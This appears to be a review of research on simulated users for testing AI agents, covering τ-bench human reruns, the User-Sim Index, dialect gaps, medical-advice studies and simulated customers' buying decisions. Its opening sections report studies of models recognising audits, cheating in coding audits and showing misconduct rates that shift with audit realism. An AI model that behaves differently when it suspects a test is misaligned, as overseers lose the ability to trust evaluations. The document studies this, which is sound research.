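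These figures show that models can pick out an audit when asked to compare transcripts, but not that they notice one while it is happening. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* leaves open whether a judgement made with a second transcript present reflects the kind of awareness that matters. The subject of a conversation also affects the judgement. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests, so some of the apparent skill at spotting audits may be a tendency to treat anything alarming as a test.

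The simulated user's messages are only one clue that an audit is not a real conversation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an experiment that isolates their effect. The auditor could ask a base model, prompted with many real WildChat messages, to write the user's lines. This raised the realism win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, close to the ideal, but did not improve the win rate of whole audits. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%. It still objected to harmful subjects and to stories that unfolded too neatly, such as one in which a user in crisis tests the assistant's reasoning one step at a time.

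Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this problem with a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Anthropic also added concrete names, places and background to the scenarios. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. But making an audit more realistic can also make it less informative, as some models then missed the temptations in the scenarios because these now came later and among more routine material.

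Other methods give the auditor more material from real use or use more computing power. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, which raised the win rate in one set of coding audits from 4.6% to 32.8%. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise the auditor's drafts and pick the most convincing one. This raised the win rate to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, but only to 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5.

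It is less clear how much recognition changes what models do. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the others. Ahlqvist and colleagues found more misconduct in three models and less in GPT-5.5 when the audits were more realistic. But the requests in the more realistic audits were also subtler, so the models may have been responding to that rather than to a stronger belief that the user was real.

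OpenAI has tried replacing simulated users with real user messages. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of these replays as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. Those tests included maths competition questions with no simulated user, so better simulated users could not have made those questions look like real conversations.

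The replays also helped predict how a model would behave after release. Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time for kinds of misconduct that became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real working environment closely enough.

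A replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how a person would respond or how problems might build up over several exchanges. It also requires recent conversations, which only the company has. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, which outside researchers can also use, their estimates of how often misconduct occurs were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own data.

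## The same tests run with people in place of the simulator

Researchers can't reliably tell from how natural a simulated message looks whether it changes a test's result. To measure the simulator's effect on a score, they can rerun the test with a person typing the customer's messages. The agent keeps the same policy and tools, the person gets the instruction that the simulator would have received, and the same program checks the final database. Apart from chance, any differences between the conversations begin with what the customer writes, so if the success rate changes, replacing the simulator with a person is the likely cause.

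### 451 people as τ-bench customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all 165 tasks in τ-bench (115 retail and 50 airline) with people in place of the simulator and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three conversations per task, each from a different group of participants. Participants read the instruction in a side panel, chatted with the agent, typed a stop command at the end and filled in a survey. Thirty-one language models played the same customers: 18 commercial models, nine with open weights, and four trained to simulate users or sound human.

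The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those that passed. The screening removed people who strayed from the instruction, which makes the rest more like simulators. It also removed people whose survey answers looked machine-written, which has the opposite effect.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared people and simulators on four dimensions, each made up of simple counts. Some of the widest differences were these:

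| Dimension | What they counted | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
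| Error reaction | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

UserLM-8B conveyed too little of its goals in the chat experiments, but here it included more identifiers than people did. The error-reaction counts are the least reliable because they include words such as "instead" even when the agent hasn't just made a mistake, for example when a customer asks for a different lamp instead.

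In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. Zhou, Sun and colleagues present this as an example of people revealing information only when asked. But both customers gave the same name and postcode, and the agent failed at first to find the participant's account. Some of the extra turns therefore came from how the agent handled a terse message, or from chance.

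### The User-Sim Index

To combine these counts, Zhou, Sun and colleagues first turn each one into a score from 0 to 100. If $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the human value, the score is the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

For GPT-4o's polite messages this gives $2\times15.3/(49.0+15.3)\times100=47.6$. The score depends on the ratio of the two values, not their difference, so a simulator that never does something people do in 1% of their messages scores zero for it, much lower than GPT-4o scores for being polite about three times as often as people.

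The average score within each dimension supplies four of the six parts of the User-Sim Index. Another part is 100 minus the calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The last part measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. The index is the plain average of all six. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, it is

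$$\frac{45.1+86.6+74.5+87.6+88.1+74.3}{6}=76.0.$$

Comparing the groups of participants with one another gives a human score of 92.7:

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |

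Communication style accounts for 42% of the gap between the two totals, and the agent's success rates account for only 4%. The total could therefore mislead someone who wants simulated users to produce accurate test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between two groups of people, but its total of 60.3 was the fourth lowest.

The index scores also add to the doubt about whether better assistants make better or worse simulators. Scores rose with general capability among OpenAI's models, but not reliably in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the far stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, although Mehri and colleagues had found Gemini 3.1 Pro among the closest to real users in conversations about coding. The four specially trained models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Prompting GPT-5 mini to behave more like the participants lowered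 its score.

### Success rates with people and with simulators

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs and put up with its errors. The agent passed fewer tasks with all four specially trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' poor instruction-following, not greater realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on average behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show how many successes or failures each habit caused.

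The simulators look better on the outcome figures than on the index. Ten of the 31 had a calibration error below 11 points, not far above the 8.1 points between groups of people. A tester who chose one of those ten would have got a fairly accurate picture of this agent, but could not have identified them without the human results.

The choice might also not carry over to another agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The order of the five on the index hardly changed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error fell from 33.9 points to 10.5. They had no human conversations with the new agent, so both figures use conversations people had with GPT-5.2. The drop suggests that the error depends on the combination of simulator and agent.

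### Ratings and the automatic reward

After each conversation, participants answered questions about the agent, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more favorably than participants did. Its ratings of whether the agent felt human-like averaged 1.11 steps higher on a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes", a gap of more than half the scale's length. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again averaged 0.83 steps higher on a five-option scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter than participants' ratings.

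Part of the difference may come from the chat window, which showed participants some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use. Some participants said this made its replies look wordy. Shop customers who see only the finished replies might rate the agent as more human-like.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's own scoring. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed its database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between the two verdicts was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

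The database check may still be right in some of those cases. A customer who hears that an exchange has gone through can't easily tell whether the agent ordered the right keyboard. The check is also stricter than a customer needs to be, since it fails a conversation in which the participant happily settles for something the instruction did not call for. And it passes an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request, even though the customer leaves without what they came for. The check measures whether the agent carried out the instruction within the shop's policy, so a company that wants to know whether its customers will come back needs to ask them.

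### Calibration error, level by level

Seshadri and colleagues introduced the calibration error in their rerun of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by success rate into six levels, from 0% to 100%, and took three from each level. They also removed names and temperaments from the instructions. For example, they renamed Yusuf Rossi "User b63" and no longer described him as detail-oriented.

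Let $s_i^{\text{people}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ be the agent's success rates at level $i$, and $w_i$ the share of the human conversations at that level. The calibration error is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|.$$

On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. These two gaps average 25.9 points. Over all six levels of success with simulated customers, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

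The overall success rates were much closer, at 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, because underestimates on the hardest tasks partly offset overestimates on others. A developer who saw only these totals could forecast the average to within about 5 points, but couldn't reliably decide which kinds of request to send to human staff. Even the average depends on the simulator, since switching simulators had changed the agent's score on the full set of retail tasks by almost 9 points.

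The error at the hardest level is probably overstated, because the same five simulated runs determine both a task's level and its simulated success rate. A task that the agent would pass 30.8% of the time in the long run still has a 16% chance ($0.692^5$) of failing all five runs and being placed at the hardest level. New simulated runs would probably have raised the 0% figure. But luck is a poor explanation for the gap at the 60% level. The agent passed about 68% of all retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so in new runs its success rate on the tasks at that level would be more likely to rise than to fall to 39%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues largely avoid the problem by grouping tasks by their average success rate across all the simulators.

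### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues recruited white Americans who speak Standard American English and Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants identified their own dialect.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
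| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

After the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for the speakers of Standard American English. The dialect gap widened with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

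The simulator's overall rate of 50.0% almost exactly matches the result for speakers of Standard American English but is more than 10 points too high for the other American group. A company that tested only with one standard simulated customer would get a single score, which would not show that the agent served some customers worse.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The study's design doesn't separate race from dialect, and a participant who speaks a dialect at home may not use it when writing to a shop. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length, with similar shares of questions and polite words. The clearest difference was in how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with the other participants.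 The averages don't show what in the messages led to this difference.

Telling the simulator where the customer came from had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Even the Indian result is not a clear improvement, because the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with Indian participants. The calibration error could still fall because the researchers sorted the tasks into new levels after changing the prompt.

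### Failures of people acting out a goal

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

They take this as a sign that real users bring ambiguity and misunderstanding that simulators lack. But it also complicates the idea that simulators make the agent's job easy. The lower success rate with people came from the customer's side. A rough estimate from these shares and the overall failure rates is that the agent alone caused 24% of the simulated conversations to fail, but only 13% of those with people.

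Some of those failures would not count as failures in a real shop. In one task, the customer's card has $1,131 left on it and the order comes to more than $1,160. The participant has to ask about splitting the payment, then about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to the cheapest version, and finally about cancelling the order. Anyone who skips a step or accepts a different solution fails the database check. A real customer has no script, so if they change their mind, the new choice is the right one.

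Participants in both τ-bench experiments were acting out assigned goals, so the agents' success rates with them, 63.6% and 45.2%, are not estimates of how the agents would do with real customers. Role-play could lower the rates, because people misread or forget instructions, or raise them, because participants lose no money by accepting the wrong item. Participants can also copy from their written brief, which may make their messages more like a simulator's than a real customer's would be. The comparison still shows that people and language models carry out the same brief differently.

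### Test questions and medical advice

Similar experiments outside customer service have found larger errors. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A GPT-4o simulator then did the same. Every time, it got far more questions right than people did, because it did not reproduce their mistakes.

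The prompted simulator was also a poor guide to which questions people would find hard. Across questions, the correlation between simulated and human accuracy was 0.41 with GPT-4o as the assistant and 0.39 with Llama. The assistant's accuracy when given the whole question, with no user, was a better predictor of the human results, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. People often asked the assistant a related but different question or left out a necessary fact, and neither kind of test captured this well.

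These participants were also working on assigned questions, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of symptoms and asked which conditions they suspected and what they would do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three quarters of the responses came from people who consulted one of three language models, and the rest came from people who used whatever they normally would. The researchers later replaced the participants with simulated patients who consulted the same models.

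Simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people using the models. The assistants had mentioned a relevant condition in at least roughly two thirds of their conversations with people, which means that many participants received a correct suggestion and did not use it.

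Bean and colleagues ran each combination of assistant and scenario ten times, but the simulated patients varied little. In 26 of 30 combinations, they all chose correctly or all chose wrongly. Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. When the simulated score for choosing a course of action was 10 points higher, the human score was only 2 to 3 points higher. The two scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. The models date from 2024 and the participants were not ill, so the exact figures may not apply to a worried patient with a current assistant. But a developer who had relied on the simulated patients would have expected much better results than people got with the same models.

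### How a ranking can survive wrong success rates

Neither τ-bench experiment can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine assistants. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked through a maths problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document with an AI assistant, then rated the tutor or assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o simulated the same users, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in those simulated conversations.

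The role-play problem is smaller here because participants picked their own maths problem or topic. But the simulator had an unusual advantage because its instructions included a profile of the real user that GPT-4o had extracted from that user's real conversation. The profile described, for example, how long the user's messages were and how they reacted to suggestions.

Dou and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between an item's two ranks among $n$ items, and there are no ties,

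$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The best profile for each task gave these results:

| What they ranked | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups (nine assistants at three difficulty levels, or with three document types) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

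Dou and colleagues emphasise the figures of 0.77 and 0.70, which support using simulators to compare assistants. These figures are also not far below the limit set by the rating model, whose rank correlation with people was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents when it rated the real conversations.

The method breaks down in the last row, document writing, where the simulator identified the clearly worse assistants but could not rank the similar ones as people did. People gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and gave the two Phi-3 models 7.45 and 5.92. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93 across all nine. The gaps among the top seven were so small that another group of people might not have reproduced their order either.

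The profiles may also have made the simulator look better than it is. They describe a user's emotional expression, including frustration, and a person is more likely to be frustrated with a bad tutor. A simulator given that profile and paired with the same tutor therefore gets a hint about the person's rating. But profiles were not needed to rank the nine tutors. A simulator without one reached a rank correlation of 0.97, equivalent to two swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

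Whether wrong scores still give the right ranking, as in Bernard and Balog's example, depends on how the errors differ between agents. Suppose that an agent really succeeds at rate $r$ and the simulator adds an error $b$. If agent A is better than agent B, the simulated scores keep them in the right order as long as

$$b_B-b_A<r_A-r_B.$$

An error that raises or lowers every agent's score equally doesn't affect the comparison between them, but one that favours the weaker agent can reverse it. Suppose agent A asks customers for missing details and agent B does not, and that with real customers A succeeds 60% of the time and B 55%. Simulated customers who volunteer everything help B more. If they raise A to 65% and B to 70%, B will wrongly appear to be the better agent.

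Dou and colleagues' later test of 18 assistants illustrates both kinds of error, although it used different problems and a model in place of human raters. The model gave GPT-4o mini an average rating of 8.56 as a tutor, compared with 7.56 from people, and gave Mistral Large 2 8.08, compared with 7.20. Both ratings were about a point too high, but the two assistants stayed in the same order. The model rated Llama 3.1 8B slightly lower than people did, at 6.48 compared with 6.70.

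A test can rank two assistants correctly and still give the wrong idea of how much better one is. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points when each model answered the questions alone. When people used the models, the lead was 9 points, or 5 if the people had first tried the question themselves. A developer deciding whether the larger model is worth its cost needs to know how big the lead is, as well as which model is ahead.

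Later results on rankings are mixed. *KnowSim* (2026) applied a version of Dou and colleagues' method to two question-answering tasks and found a rank correlation with people of at most 0.49 after removing the differences between levels within each task. In the SimulatorArena figures for 27 groups, a simulator could raise its correlation somewhat just by getting lower ratings on harder problems, so *KnowSim*'s stricter calculation may explain part of the drop.

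*EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models help people manage their emotions, ranked assistants using two simulators from different companies. The two rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with the ranking by human judges. Judging the simulators by how well they agreed with each other would therefore overestimate how well they agreed with people.

The agents that developers most need to compare are often close in quality. In *GAUGE* (2026), a model judge ranked 25 customer-service agents from their simulated conversations. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by automatic reward, and at 0.93 when a different model played the customers. But the judge preferred the agent with the lower reward 31% of the time when two agents' rewards were nearly equal, and less than 1% of the time when they were far apart. These errors were measured against the automatic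 reward, which agreed poorly with people's judgements on τ-bench, so the error rate against human preferences could be higher or lower.

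## Whether simulated users get frustrated, refuse and leave

Comparisons that assign people and simulators a goal can reveal differences in how they talk, such as the excess politeness that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found, but they can't show whether a simulated customer refuses when a real one would. A participant told to return an air purifier will not decide halfway through to keep it, and a τ-bench simulated customer is supposed to continue until the goal is met. Real customers lose interest, put off the decision or close the window, and a company whose agent sells things needs to know how often.

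*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) calls this second property decision fidelity. A simulator has it if its users become interested, hesitate and back out as real people do when the choice has consequences. A simulated shopper who types "nah too pricey" may sound human, but the simulator is still wrong if real shoppers in that position usually buy.

### Customers who could say no

Chen used 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking company's AI sales agent and parents looking for partners for their adult children. 793 of them resulted in a verified payment. Chen cut each buyer's conversation off at the first payment, because later messages about the service would have revealed the outcome.

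The test compares one message at a time. Chen picked points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each customer's messages. At each point, a Claude model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A model judge then assigned both the real message and the simulated one to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The depth bias is the difference between the two stage numbers:

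$$D = d_{\text{simulated}} - d_{\text{real}}.$$

For example, one parent wrote "Busy" (0) where the simulated parent asked "How much?" (3), so the depth bias was 3. Chen averaged the bias over each conversation, then over each group of customers, and took the contrast

$$\Delta = \bar D_{\text{non-buyers}} - \bar D_{\text{buyers}}.$$

Errors that affect everyone equally cancel out. If the judge rates every message half a stage too high, the real and simulated scores both rise by 0.5 and $D$ stays the same. If the simulator makes all customers half a stage too keen and non-buyers another 0.3 too keen, the bias is 0.8 for non-buyers and 0.5 for buyers, and the contrast is still 0.3.

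| Simulator | Conversations | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 374 | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | 200 | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | 200 | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Chen shuffled the buyer and non-buyer labels at random, and only about 0.02% of shuffles produced a contrast as large as the first one. The second row shows that the result is not unique to Claude.

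Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Deliberation (the "considering" stage) appeared in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones, while 4.3% of both showed someone on the point of buying. The simulator portrayed people as thinking it over when real people were backing out. For example, where a parent wrote "No need", the simulated parent wrote "Tell me about it".

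Chen describes the match with eventual buyers as almost exact, but the average bias of +0.09 comes from larger errors that partly cancel out. The bias was +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. The simulated buyers were too keen at the first two points and not keen enough at the third, shortly before the real ones paid.

The errors also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers were considering the service, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. If a developer used this simulator to train a sales agent and rewarded it for getting customers to consider the service, the agent would learn to pitch too often.

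### Telling the simulator that it may lose interest

Chen tried to fix this by changing the prompt, telling the simulator that real parents may be cold, impatient or uninterested, and that it should not feign interest to be polite. This cut the shortfall in non-buyers' resistance from 11.6 percentage points to 1.7. But the simulated buyers were now less keen than the real ones, and the contrast between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be uninterested.

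That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show a contrast on this test. The simulator is given the conversation so far but not whether the customer eventually pays, and the customer's real next message often contains a clue to the outcome.

Suppose 100 parents have identical conversations up to some point. Then 50 ask the price (stage 3), and 40 of those eventually buy. The other 50 say they are busy (stage 0), and 10 of those eventually buy. The real messages average 2.4 among buyers and 0.6 among non-buyers. A perfect simulator asks the price half the time and says it is busy the other half, so it averages 1.5 in both groups. Its bias is +0.9 for non-buyers and −0.9 for buyers, a contrast of 1.8, even though it reproduces the parents' messages in the right proportions.

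A perfect simulator should instead have an average bias of zero across all customers. About 72% of the customers in Chen's data did not buy, and weighting buyers and non-buyers by their real shares gives an average bias of about 0.31 for the first Claude simulator and 0.02 for the one told it may lose interest. So the first simulator did overstate customers' interest, and the new instruction may have fixed most of the problem. The instructed simulator's errors could still cancel out in the average, but the contrast of 0.29 is not evidence that the instruction failed.

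The same problem affects Chen's finding that the contrast grew from 0.05 at the first point to 0.71 at the last. A customer's next message predicts the outcome better when payment is close, so the contrast would probably grow even with a perfect simulator. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) describes Chen's result more cautiously, as showing that groups of customers differ less when simulated than they do in reality.

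Chen's single-author study covers one company in one country, where parents negotiate for their children and often refuse indirectly to save face. Chen has not released the conversations, so other researchers can't relabel them. When a DeepSeek model replaced the Claude judge on 150 conversations, the contrast was 0.35, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. But both judges might mistake a curt message for resistance, and nobody has checked their labels against human labels.

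The paper's title also claims more than the experiment tested. Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had written one. The simulator always had to write one too, so the experiment did not measure whether simulated customers go silent. Chen expects the gap to be wider in complete simulated conversations but did not run any.

Other studies suggest that simulated people decide differently from real ones. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers who were free to buy nothing still put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), 14% of 31,865 real sessions on a shopping site ended in a purchase. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many real visitors are only browsing and a product in the cart is not yet a sale. The second study also found that a model fine-tuned on real shoppers'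 clicks was better than prompted models at predicting whether they would buy.

Simulated people may also be persuaded by different arguments than real people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models agree with people about which arguments change a mind. Agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A sales agent tuned on such simulated customers could learn the wrong arguments even if those customers refused as often as real ones.

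### A good recommender and a deliberately bad one

Chen's customers all dealt with the same sales agent. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, used two versions of a clothing recommender to test how simulated users react to an unfamiliar agent. The researchers paid 897 people to shop as if for themselves and collected 4,146 conversations. The participants spent none of their own money, so they had less at stake than Chen's customers, but they followed their own tastes and could stop at any point for any reason.

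The researchers sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a recommender designed to be bad. It had a weaker search system and instructions to subtly misread keywords, dwell on unimportant details and volunteer fun facts. When one shopper asked for black heels to wear to a wedding, it mentioned brides who supposedly wear black shoes to symbolise commitment until death. Shoppers reported more frustration with this recommender than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06, where 1 is the maximum) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

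Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator received only written instructions, which allowed it to quit if it felt "overly annoyed". The example-based simulator also received the three most similar real conversations before each message. The third was fine-tuned on the real conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each recommender, and the researchers applied three checks.

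The first check compares 11 counts, such as the number of turns, words and rejected recommendations. For each count, let $F(x)$ be the share of conversations with a value of $x$ or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between people and the simulator:

$$\max_x \left|F_{\text{people}}(x)-F_{\text{simulator}}(x)\right|.$$

If 70% of real conversations but only 20% of simulated ones end within three turns, the distance between them is at least 0.5. With the good recommender, the example-based simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on nine of the 11 counts, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on eight. With the bad recommender, the example-based simulator was closer on ten and the fine-tuned one on nine.

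The second check uses a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. All three simulators failed it. On average, the discriminator gave their conversations a 0.4% chance of being human. Even a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. But a discriminator trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations classified nearly all of the fine-tuned simulators' conversations as human, so fine-tuning did remove the more obvious flaws.

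For the third check, which Meshi and colleagues call counterfactual validation, they rebuilt the example-based and fine-tuned simulators using only conversations with the good recommender. They then tried both on the bad one. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, a post on Google's research blog, report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. These are some of their distances from people who used the bad recommender:

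| Count | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Preferences stated | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Real data clearly helped, but the number of turns was the worst match of all 11 counts for every simulator. Two random groups of people who used the good recommender were only 0.03 apart in number of turns. The prompted simulator's shoppers, at least, probably stayed too long, because most real conversations ended within three turns. The distance alone doesn't show whether simulated shoppers left too late or too early.

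The comparison between the two data-based simulators is less certain. The paper's text says that the example-based simulator adapted better on eight of the 11 counts, but its published distances favour the fine-tuned one on eight. Oddly, the fine-tuned simulator matched people's behaviour with the bad recommender better, on eight counts, when it was trained only on data from the good recommender than when it was trained on data from both. Training on real reactions to a bad recommender should not make a simulator worse at imitating them, so chance differences between training runs may be substantial.

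Frustration is also harder to measure than conversation length. When a model judge estimated it from the text, its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with what the shoppers reported. For human outsiders, the correlation was 0.12. A simulator can therefore match how frustrated shoppers seem to an observer without matching how frustrated they are, which could matter when predicting whether they will come back.

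### Simulated users designed to be difficult

Some researchers deliberately make simulated users difficult rather than relying on a bad agent to frustrate them, but the effect of a prompt alone often fades. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. Human annotators judged that the trait had faded by the end of 94.3% of the conversations.

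He and colleagues got more lasting results by adjusting the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each trait, they took four pairs of replies that differed mainly in how strongly they showed it. If $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the average activations for the stronger and weaker reply in pair $i$, the trait's direction is

$$v=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right).$$

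When a multiple of $v$ was added to the model's activations while it wrote the user's messages, the trait stayed steady in 24.8% of conversations and grew stronger in 52.4%.

Agents did worse with these users on an extended version of τ-bench. Averaged over the four traits, success on retail tasks fell by 28% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-5 and only 2% for GLM-4.5, relative to each agent's score with ordinary simulated users. The paper's text gives 46% as the largest drop, but its results include a 63% drop for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers.

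Some of these failures may be caused by the simulator. In one example, a customer wants to downgrade five business-class bookings to economy. The sceptical version of this customer argues about giving any details, then ends the conversation as soon as the agent reports changing one booking. The agent also made a mistake, because it requested business class again while telling the customer that the seat was now in economy. But even without that mistake, the agent could not have completed all five changes, because the customer left after the first.

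Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, avoid this problem by having another model track what the user has told the agent. The simulated user can't leave until it has conveyed the whole task. They tested four kinds of difficult behaviour on τ-bench, with these success rates for two of the agents:

| Simulated user | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
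| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Asks for services that don't exist | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| Chats about unrelated things | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Gets angry about delays and failures | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Sends fragments of messages | 45.4% | 39.3% |

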